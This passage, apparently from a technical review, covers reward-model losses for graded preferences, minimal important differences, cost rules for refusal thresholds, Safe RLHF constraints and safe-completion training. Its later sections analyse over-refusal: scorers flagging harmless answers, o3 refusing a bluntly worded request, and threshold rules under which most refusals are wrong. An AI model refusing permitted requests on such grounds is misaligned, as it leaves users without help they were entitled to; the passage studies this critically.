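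Learning the thresholds during training also made predictions of strength more accurate. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model came within one level 72.5 percent of the time, though it predicted the exact level only 29.7 percent of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to finished models that had used the other losses, the best came within one level 48.7 percent of the time and predicted the exact level 16.1 percent of the time.

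To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly moved a share of the training labels one level up or down. The average RewardBench score was 0.843 with the original labels and between 0.808 and 0.846 with shifted ones, with the highest score coming from shifting every label. Completely random labels lowered the score more, to 0.757 when half the data had them.

A one-level shift is milder than the error in harm grades. It can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, whereas about a quarter of one-step gaps in the running example are in the wrong direction. Random replacement can reverse preferences, so it is the more relevant test for such data.

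The shifted-label scores also varied by almost four points, with no trend. Each score came from a single training run, so differences of two or three points between losses may be due to chance. The next table compares the symmetric ordinal loss, whose negative thresholds mirror its positive ones, with the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in each setting.

| Data and base model | Best simpler loss, safety | Ordinal, safety | Best simpler loss, average | Ordinal, average |
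|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.885 (margin) | 0.897 | 0.802 (margin) | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.824 (scaled) | 0.708 | 0.800 (scaled) | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.857 (margin) | 0.761 | 0.807 (soft label) | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.823 (soft label) | 0.808 | 0.805 (soft label) | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.700 (margin) | 0.695 | 0.756 (scaled) | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.723 (scaled) | 0.753 | 0.730 (scaled) | 0.764 |

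At least one simpler loss beat the ordinal loss on average score in three of the six settings and on safety score in four. But no single simpler loss was best in every setting, and a developer can't know in advance which one will do best. Averaged over the six settings, the ordinal loss scored 0.785 and the scaled loss, the best of the others, scored 0.768. On safety alone, the ordinal, scaled and margin losses were nearly equal, at 0.770, 0.768 and 0.767. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the ordinal loss had the best safety score in five of the six settings. These results are a reasonable case for the ordinal loss, but they aren't strong enough to rule out the scaled loss, which is simpler.

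### What the inner threshold measures

Whether a learned zone for "about equal" can serve as an MID depends on what the raters were asked. At the inner threshold, the model predicts that half the labels will favour the better response and the other half will call the pair equal or favour the other response. This resembles MID50, the gap at which half of the judges report an important difference, but the raters said only which response was better and by how much, not whether the difference was important.

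Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2 raters no option to call two responses equal, because they wanted them to look closely at small differences. A label of 0 arose when raters' judgements roughly cancelled out, for example when two slightly preferred one response and one slightly preferred the other. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of training and kept 6,766. The ordinal models trained on 8,677 pairs, almost exactly the number there would be if the pairs labelled 0 were included.

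The inner threshold for these data is therefore roughly the point where raters begin to agree on the direction of a difference. This is closer to a detectable difference than to an important one, although the threshold isn't set at a 95 percent confidence level. If raters disagreed more, the zone could widen even if no one's idea of an important difference had changed.

To get an importance threshold, a developer could use the same loss but have judges choose between "A is importantly more harmful", "no important difference" and "B is importantly more harmful". The model would then need only two thresholds, and the positive one would be a kind of MID50 in reward units. Its value would apply only to that model, because the penalty affects the scale of both the thresholds and the rewards.

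### Strength without numerical grades

Raters may find it easier to say which of two differences is larger than to put a number on either. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use such judgements to set margins. If the contrast in one pair is stronger than in another, the loss for the stronger pair is

−log σ(g(strong) − g(weak)).

The weaker pair's reward gap, g(weak), is the margin for the stronger pair. Training treats g(weak) as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker pair's order. The researchers also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

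They applied this to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot itself on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used the numerical scores in their data to work out which pairs were stronger. The table gives accuracy on test pairs, the RewardBench safety score, and how often another reward model rated the chatbot's answers above those of a chatbot trained without margins. All figures are percentages.

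| Training | Test accuracy | Safety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2 | 71.5 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2 | 71.2 | 54.9 |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.9 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by the score difference | 72.1 | 75.5 | 53.7 |
| Compared pairs, each pair equally often as the stronger one | 80.0 | 81.3 | 57.8 |
| Compared pairs, chosen at random | 71.1 | 81.9 | 62.4 |

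Using each pair equally often gave by far the best test accuracy, but random choice, which favours strong pairs, gave better answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that equal use raised accuracy on weak pairs but lowered it on strong ones, and they suspect that it overfitted to noise in the weak pairs. Training that raises accuracy on one-step harm pairs might similarly lower it on the differences that matter most.

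The gain on safety disappeared in a more realistic test, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged which pairs in a set of 5,000 were stronger. The safety score was 62.4, compared with 65.0 without margins. The win rate was still the best of the methods tested, at 65 percent. The experiment didn't include human raters, who might do better or worse than the model.

In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) derived margins for safety data from a language model's internal representations. They had a model without safeguards answer harmful questions, and paired each answer with a refusal such as "I cannot answer that". They averaged the differences between the model's representations of the answers and the refusals to get a "direction of safety". For each training pair, they measured how far apart the two responses were along this direction. They then sorted the pairs by this distance into ten bins of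 equal size, with margins from 0.1 to 1.

These margins raised accuracy by an average of 2.05 points on one harmlessness dataset and 2.34 points on another, Safe RLHF, across four reward models. Gains on Safe RLHF ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. Binning helped because it ignored small differences between margins that were probably noise. On Safe RLHF, it added at least 1.4 points compared with unbinned margins. Smaller reward models did better with fewer bins, the smallest with three. This is some evidence for using coarse margins when a reward model is weak.

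The direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so it may measure how much a response resembles a refusal. If so, it would be a poor guide to the two diet answers, since neither is a refusal. Feng and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes picked harmless but irrelevant responses. When a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the margins instead of a 7-billion one, two of the four reward models did worse on Safe RLHF than they did without margins. A developer would have to check automatic margins against human judgements of severity before relying on them.

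Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of pairs by strength, within groups where the strength signal is comparable, such as pairs judged by the same person. For two pairs, the model maximises

[e^g(strong) / (e^g(strong) + e^g(weak) + 1)] × [e^g(weak) / (e^g(weak) + 1)].

The 1 stands for a fixed reference pair with no difference. The formula rewards the model for making both gaps positive and the stronger one larger, without setting how much larger. With a single pair in the group, it reduces to the plain loss. Comparing pairs only within one rater's work also removes much of the effect of raters using words such as "slightly" differently.

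One study tested three signals of preference strength on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Ranking pairs by how well the four agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the plain loss, averaged over 30 training runs. It also matched the plain loss's score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by the strength people stated, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, did poorly.

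Agreement measures how certain the direction of a pair is, while stated strength is closer to how large raters think the difference is. So the clearest gain came from better information about certainty. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the test disadvantaged stated strength, because it had only two levels, which raters used unevenly, and pairs with the same level can't be ranked. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to get the direction right before adding anything for the size of the difference.

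### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that no published experiment has tested. It uses soft labels to represent the probability that a pair is in the right order and, separately, extra weight to represent the probability that the difference matters.

1. Give each pair a soft label equal to the probability that its direction is right. Pairs with equal grades get 0.5, and the developer keeps some of them as ties.
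2. Give each pair a weight of 1 + P, where P is the probability that the true difference exceeds the MID.
3. Have separate judges assign each response a consequence class, such as minor, moderate or severe harm. If the share C of judges who place the two responses in different classes, in the same order as the grades, is larger than P, use 1 + C as the weight.

For the running example, with one rater per response and an MID of 1.1 grades, the first two steps give these values.

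| Observed gap | Soft label | Chance of exceeding the MID | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grade | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 grades | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 grades | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 4 grades | 0.995 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

These figures are for randomly picked pairs. For two answers to the same prompt, the one-grade row would have a soft label of 0.71 and a chance of 0.15 under the earlier assumption. The maximum weight of 2 is arbitrary, and a developer should tune it.

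The crash-diet answers would get a weight of about 1.26 or less, since judges would probably put them in the same class. Suppose instead that one answer suggests skipping dinner, the other recommends a toxic slimming drug, and careless raters give them a 2 and a 3. If four of five judges put the second answer in a higher class, the pair gets a weight of 1.8 even though the grades differ by only one. If the judges' classes contradict the grades, the pair should go to another rater before training.

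A developer who prefers a margin could use the larger of P and C as the margin instead of adding it to the weight. For the one-step pair with soft labels, a margin of 0.26 would raise the reward gap from 0.48 to 0.55, and a full margin of 1 would raise it to 0.86. Weights seem safer because they don't require a gap of any particular size, and the scaled loss has done at least as well as the margin loss in most comparisons.

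Counting the noise twice makes reward gaps smaller than under the plain loss, by about 41 to 45 percent for true differences between half a grade and two grades. Because the reduction is similar across that range, it should hardly change the order of responses. But developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, and they would have to reset that balance.

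To test the procedure, a developer could collect several unsafe responses to each of a few hundred prompts. Each training response would get one harm grade, and each test response would get about 20, enough to detect a difference of half a grade. Other judges would decide which differences between test responses were important. The developer would then train reward models on the same pairs with the plain loss, a margin of one unit per grade, soft labels alone, and soft labels with the proposed weights. A fifth version would shuffle those weights among the pairs, to check that any gain depends on which pair gets which weight. Each version would need at least five training runs because results vary between runs.

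The main result would be each reward model's accuracy on test pairs with an important difference in severity, and any loss of accuracy on the other pairs. The developer should also train a chatbot with each reward model and count its severe responses and needless refusals, since a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce better answers. If soft labels alone did as well as the full procedure, using the MID would not have improved training.

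## Setting refusal thresholds on noisy severity scores

The minimal important difference (MID) is a difference between two scores, so it can't by itself determine which answers to withhold. A gap of 1.1 grades could separate a harmless answer from a slightly careless one, or a dangerous answer from a disastrous one. To set a refusal threshold, which is a level on a single score, a developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

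### The level that people call acceptable

The closest clinical equivalent to a refusal threshold is the patient acceptable symptom state, the level of symptoms that the average patient considers acceptable. Cronström, Ingelsrud and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation threshold values for patient-reported outcomes*, compared this level with the change that counts as important in people with hip or knee arthritis who followed an app-based exercise and education programme. Their pain averaged 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 at the start. An improvement of 1 point was important, but the acceptable level was 3, so a patient whose pain fell from 5 to 4 had an important improvement but was still above the acceptable level. After three months, 80 percent of the patients with knee arthritis reported an important improvement in pain, but only 43 percent called their current state satisfactory.

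Researchers estimate the acceptable level by asking patients whether their current state is satisfactory and comparing the answers with their current scores, not with changes in score. They mostly use the same statistical methods as for the MID, including predictive modelling and the ROC method. They can also take only the patients who say "yes" and find the score that three quarters of them match or better. *Minimal important difference and patient acceptable symptom state for common outcome instruments*, an analysis of a trial on broken upper arms, used this second method with patients who were "satisfied" or "very satisfied".

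These methods can produce very different thresholds. In *Defining cut-off values for disease activity states and improvement scores*, the proposed acceptable levels for one arthritis score ranged from 1 to 4.2. *Patient Acceptable Symptom State Thresholds for IKDC-SKF and KOOS* followed people for ten years after a knee ligament injury, and 78 percent of them called their state acceptable. The thresholds from predictive modelling classified 81 to 93 percent as being in an acceptable state, while the ROC thresholds classified only 48 to 71 percent that way.

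The definition of "acceptable" can matter even more. *Minimal important difference and patient acceptable symptom state for pain, Constant-Murley score* reports shoulder pain during activity on a scale from 0 to 100. Its acceptable level is 9 or 10 points if only "very satisfied" patients count, and between 26 and 29 if "satisfied" patients count too.

A developer could estimate an acceptable level of harm by showing judges one response at a time and asking, "Is this an acceptable answer for a chatbot to give?" Other people would rate the severity of the same responses. Unlike patients in medicine, who judge their own symptoms, these judges would be accepting risks for other people. Their standards might also depend on the other answers they had read, since Cronström and colleagues found that patients who started with more pain accepted worse results.

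The arthritis study also estimated the level at which patients thought the treatment had failed, which was about 5 for pain. Scores between 3 and 5 were therefore neither acceptable nor a failure. A harm scale could have a similar middle range, where a partial answer might be better than a full answer or a refusal.

### What the important difference can still do

The MID can help show whether the response that replaces a withheld answer is a real improvement. Suppose a crash-diet answer has a true severity of 2.6 and the highest acceptable level is 2.5. With an MID of 1.1, a refusal with a severity of 0.3 would be an important improvement. The same diet with a vague caution might have a severity of 2.1, which is acceptable, but the 0.5-grade drop is too small to be an important improvement.

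The same reasoning applies to moving the threshold. A developer learns more from looking at the responses the move changes than from comparing answers just above and just below the line, because any threshold separates some answers that are nearly identical. Suppose a stricter threshold replaces another 5 percent of responses, each with one that is 2 grades less harmful. Average severity falls by only 0.1 grades, but one response in 20 is meaningfully safer.

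### A cost rule for refusing

Let p be the probability that an answer is unacceptably harmful. If the system refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong refusal. If it complies, the expected cost is p × the cost of a wrong compliance. Refusing is cheaper when

p > cost of wrong refusal / (cost of wrong refusal + cost of wrong compliance).

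If the penalty is 1 for a wrong refusal and 9 for a wrong compliance, the system should refuse when p, the probability that complying would be wrong, exceeds 0.10. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties.

In the running example, the average severity is 1.5 and a single rater's reliability is 0.55. If one rater gives an answer a 2, the best estimate of its true severity is 1.5 + 0.55 × (2 − 1.5), or 1.775, with a standard error of 0.597. With an unacceptable level of 2.5,

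p = 1 − Φ((2.5 − 1.775) / 0.597) = 0.11.

This probability is just above 0.10, so the system refuses. If five raters give the answer an average of 2, the estimate rises to 1.93, but the standard error falls to 0.33. The probability is then 0.04, so the system complies.

| Average rating | Chance that true severity exceeds 2.5, one rater | Chance, five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | less than 0.1% |
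| 2 | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | 38% | 81% |
| 4 | 74% | more than 99% |

With one rater per answer, the system would withhold both crash-diet answers, graded 2 and 3. If five raters graded each answer and the averages were the same, it would withhold only the answer without the warning.

Whether to refuse depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the ratings. For a single rating of 2, refusing is better only if wrongly complying is at least 8 times as bad as wrongly refusing. For an average of 2 from five raters, it has to be at least 22 times as bad. The ratings don't show how bad each error is, so a developer has to judge that separately for each subject.

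The rule also assumes that all unacceptable answers are equally harmful. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong refusal, 9 for a moderate harm and 900 for a severe harm. An answer with a 5 percent chance of moderate harm and a 0.2 percent chance of severe harm has an expected loss of 0.45 + 1.8 = 2.25. Refusing has an expected loss of less than 1, so the system should refuse, even though the total chance of unacceptable harm is only 5.2 percent. If the possible consequences differ greatly, a developer should add up the expected loss for each consequence class instead of using a single probability.

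### Whether uncertainty should produce refusals

When severity is uncertain, the cost rule favours the less serious mistake. If wrongly refusing has a weight of 1 and wrongly showing an answer has a weight of 9, the system will usually refuse. With weights of 4 and 1, it would refuse only if the probability that the answer should be refused was above 0.80. It would then show an answer that a single rater had graded 4 but withhold one that five raters had all graded 4.

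The next table shows how often the system would refuse with costs of 1 and 9. For simplicity, ratings in this calculation can fall anywhere on the scale, not only on whole grades.

| Information about each answer | All refusals | Wrong refusals | Unacceptable answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 36% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Five raters | 24% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Perfect information | 13% | 0% | 0% |

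With one rater, about two thirds of the refusals are wrong. The policy is still correct given the losses from each kind of mistake and the information available, but better ratings would reduce both kinds. Going from one rater to five lowers the expected loss per 100 answers from about 39 to 18, where a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1. Four extra ratings per answer are therefore worth buying if together they cost less than about a fifth of the loss from a wrong refusal. They are most useful for answers near the cut-off.

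People can't rate every answer before a user sees it, so in practice an automatic scorer would rate them. The developer would use human ratings to measure the scorer's error and set the cut-off.

A scorer's mistakes may be concentrated in certain subjects. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a novelist asking how a character could pick a lock. The answer says that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model from Safe RLHF, a method for training a chatbot with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, rated the answer unsafe. It also rated as unsafe a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". A low threshold on such a scorer would mostly withhold answers that mention sensitive subjects, whether or not the answers are harmful.

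The paper attributes part of the problem to the training data. Five responses to one prompt provide five labels of safe or unsafe but ten comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels as responses are added. In the paper's example, the comparisons outweigh the labels and push a safe response into the unsafe range. The paper instead uses a classifier trained only on the labels, which matched human safety judgements about 92 percent of the time. But those labels count any information that could help someone cause harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so the classifier could still lead a model to refuse legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

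Needless refusals can also do harm. A person who gets no answer about safe fasting might follow worse advice from elsewhere. The penalty for a wrong refusal should include this risk as well as the user's annoyance. If a developer sets the penalty near zero, the rule will result in refusing almost everything.

### Llama 2's cut-off

Touvron and colleagues published an early example of a cut-off for Llama 2, filtering out responses as unsafe if their safety score was below 0.15. On their safety test, 89 percent of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe (the precision), but the cut-off caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses (the recall).

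The cut-off controlled which reward the chatbot received in training and was not a rule for refusing users. The reward came from the safety model if the prompt was tagged for possible safety problems or the response scored below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. The low recall therefore mattered mainly for untagged prompts, where an unsafe response scoring above 0.15 could earn a reward for being helpful.

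If the score were a true probability of being safe, a cut-off of 0.15 would mean acting only when the chance of harm exceeded 85 percent. The cost rule would justify this only if a false alarm were almost six times as bad as a missed harm, which seems unlikely for a safety filter. This doesn't show that the cut-off was wrong, because a reward model's scores are not necessarily accurate probabilities.

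Precision would also change with the share of responses that are unsafe. If half of the responses in the safety test were unsafe, but only 5 percent of those to untagged prompts were, precision would fall from 89 percent on the first set to 30 percent on the second, with the same error rates. A developer who borrows a cut-off from another dataset should recalculate both figures.

### Safe RLHF and constraints on the average

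*Safe RLHF* (2023) sets the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at a cost of zero, as does the related PKU-SafeRLHF project. The original aim was to make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. The researchers considered this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead.

Training maximises helpfulness minus λ × harm score, where λ is the weight given to harm. λ rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls once it is below. None of the seven fixed weights tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the changing weight.

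After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, according to human labels. The whole drop can't be attributed to the average constraint, because from the second round the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

A model's average harm cost can satisfy a safety constraint even when many of its responses are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another, which is unsafe, has a cost of 5, but their average of −2.5 satisfies the constraint. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with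 the average constraint did not make it any safer.

They solve this by replacing each response's cost with max(cost, 0), so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The two responses then average 2.5 and break the constraint. With the same starting model, this change reduced the number of unsafe responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a similar formula but takes the average first, which gives max(−2.5, 0), or zero, so very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

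Even without negative costs, a low average can hide severe harm. If 2 percent of responses have a severity of 4 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.08. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any limit on the average allows some cases to exceed any higher threshold, as long as the share of those cases multiplied by the threshold is below the limit.

### Constraints on probabilities and distributions

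Later methods change the constraint in different ways, and not all of them deal with rare harms. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) test the trained model on held-out prompts. They calculate an upper confidence limit for its average cost and return no model if that limit is too high. This protects against an average that looks safe only by luck. But suppose that half of 1,000 responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5. The 95 percent upper confidence limit for the average is about −2.1, so the model would pass a test with a threshold of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe.

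Entesari and Fazlyab directly limit the share of safety examples that get worse when they fine-tune a chatbot on new material. For no more than 5 percent of these examples may the log probability of the desired safe response fall by more than 0.1 from the old model to the new one. In their experiments, half of the new material was harmful, and they report that the method outperformed earlier defences across three tasks and three models.

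Training can't use a simple count of bad cases, because the count jumps when a loss crosses the 0.1 threshold. The researchers replace it with a smooth upper bound, max(1 + 10 × (loss − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to max(10 × loss, 0). With these settings, the constraint keeps the average loss below 0.005, counting negative losses as zero. Improvements on other examples therefore can't offset a loss, and at most 5 percent of the losses can exceed 0.1.

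If a developer measured harm in severity grades, the MID could serve as the allowed amount. The constraint would then limit the share of prompts on which the new model's answer is more harmful than the old one's by at least the MID. A limit on unacceptable answers would use the acceptable level instead of the MID.

Other methods use conditional value at risk, the average over the worst part of a distribution. For 100 responses and a share of 5 percent, it is the average of the five worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a chatbot to raise the average reward of its worst responses instead of all its responses.

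Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the original model's. They sort both sets of costs and subtract the new cost from the original one at each rank. The reductions must add up to at least a set amount, and the developer can give more weight to the worst ranks.

The unweighted version produced 92 percent safe responses, about the same as Safe RLHF's 93 percent. The version that counted only the worst responses produced 97 percent. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst responses had lower costs, which is what a developer concerned about rare harms would want. It was also less helpful. The benefit therefore seems to come from weighting the worst cases rather than from comparing whole distributions.

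These percentages come from the cost model that guided the training, so they may be too favourable. GPT-4o-mini, an independent judge, compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench. The version that counted only the worst responses won 29 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A version with gradually increasing weights did better, winning 30 percent and losing 21. The constraint also adds up reductions without subtracting increases, so improvements among mild responses could offset worse severe ones. The researchers' guarantee holds only if there are no increases.

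Limits on the worst cases are more sensitive to rating error than limits on the average, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average but increase the number of extreme ratings. In the running example, 13 percent of responses have a true severity above 2.5, but about 20 percent of single ratings would be a 3 or a 4. With five raters per response, 15 percent of the averages would exceed 2.5. A developer who limits the share of high ratings should correct for this excess, or the chatbot will become more cautious than intended.

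A developer may also want to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harm without retraining. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have a chatbot write several answers and pick the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ × cost. They find λ with a small set of test prompts, relying on the fact that average cost never rises as λ increases. To set a new harm limit, a developer only has to find a new λ, but the limit still applies to the average cost. With the Configurable Reward Model, a developer can instead change the model's written policy.

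### Safe-completion training

All these methods can still lead to a choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a training method, used for GPT-5 in 2025, that encourages responses between these two. The chatbot can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer.

The new approach was meant to address a weakness in o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. When given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, o3 answered the more neutral one in full and refused the blunter one. The new approach evaluates the content of the answer, although the chatbot should still refuse a user who clearly states an intention to cause harm.

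The reward is helpfulness × safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a minor or borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful indirectly, by explaining a refusal or offering a safer way to reach the user's goal. The scores in this table are invented.

| Response to the crash-diet request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
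| Full crash diet | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explanation of the risks and a slower plan | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The slower plan wins easily here. But if the scorer gave the full diet 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63 and it would win. Only a safety score of 0 rules out a response, so the chatbot can still gain from a minor violation if the violation makes the answer helpful enough. Small errors in the severity score can therefore change which response training favours.

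The cost rule shows why a middle option is useful. Suppose a partial answer costs 0.3 if the full answer would have been acceptable and 1 if it would have been unacceptable, because some risk remains. With the earlier costs of 1 and 9, a partial answer has the lowest expected cost when the chance of unacceptable harm is between about 4 and 41 percent. That range includes a diet answer that one rater graded 2 or 3 and one that averaged 2 across five raters. The system would refuse only above 41 percent, instead of above 10.

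### Safety and severity by user intent

OpenAI tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in other ways. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, malicious or "dual-use", meaning their purpose was unclear.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for the other two groups of prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three groups, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Safe responses also became more helpful, most of all for malicious prompts. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, because the safe-completion model offered explanations and alternatives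 where the other model only refused.

The remaining unsafe responses were also less severe. For malicious prompts, the clearest change was a smaller share of high-severity responses and a larger share of low-severity ones. For benign and dual-use prompts, unsafe responses shifted from moderate harm to low or negligible harm. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses about biological risks, 14.7 percent were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

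Measuring severe failures as a share of unsafe responses can mislead, because adding many minor failures would lower that share without preventing any severe ones. This matters for the controlled pair, where safe-completion training slightly increased unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illegal activity. But the researchers also calculated the results as shares of all responses, and severity still fell.

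### Whether the human safety scores exceed rating error

OpenAI also had three to five people review each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated safety as 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe), without seeing the company's policy.

| Pair | Average, refusal training | Average, safe-completion training | Difference | 95% margin of error |
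|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled models | 2.51 | 2.57 | 0.06 | ±0.02 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 2.46 | 2.59 | 0.13 | ±0.03 |

The margins in the last column come from the published standard errors. Both differences are well above their margins, but the margins may be too narrow. The standard errors are about the size expected if every rating were independent, but several people rated the same response. If each response had four ratings and a single rating's reliability were 0.55, the margins should be about 1.6 times as wide, or ±0.04 and ±0.05, which both differences would still exceed. Comparing the two responses to each prompt might narrow the margins again, since the same reviewers rated both.

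The differences between the averages are therefore probably real, but they may not be important. They are only 2 and 4 percent of the scale's range, and no anchor links the scale to consequences. The MID of 1.1 grades from the running example doesn't apply here because it is for pairs of single responses on a different scale.

The averages also don't show how the improvement is spread across responses. If 2 percent of responses went from 0 to 3 and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.06. It would rise by the same amount if 6 percent went from 2 to 3, which would matter much less. The full ratings suggest that some of the change was at the dangerous end. The share of responses rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.
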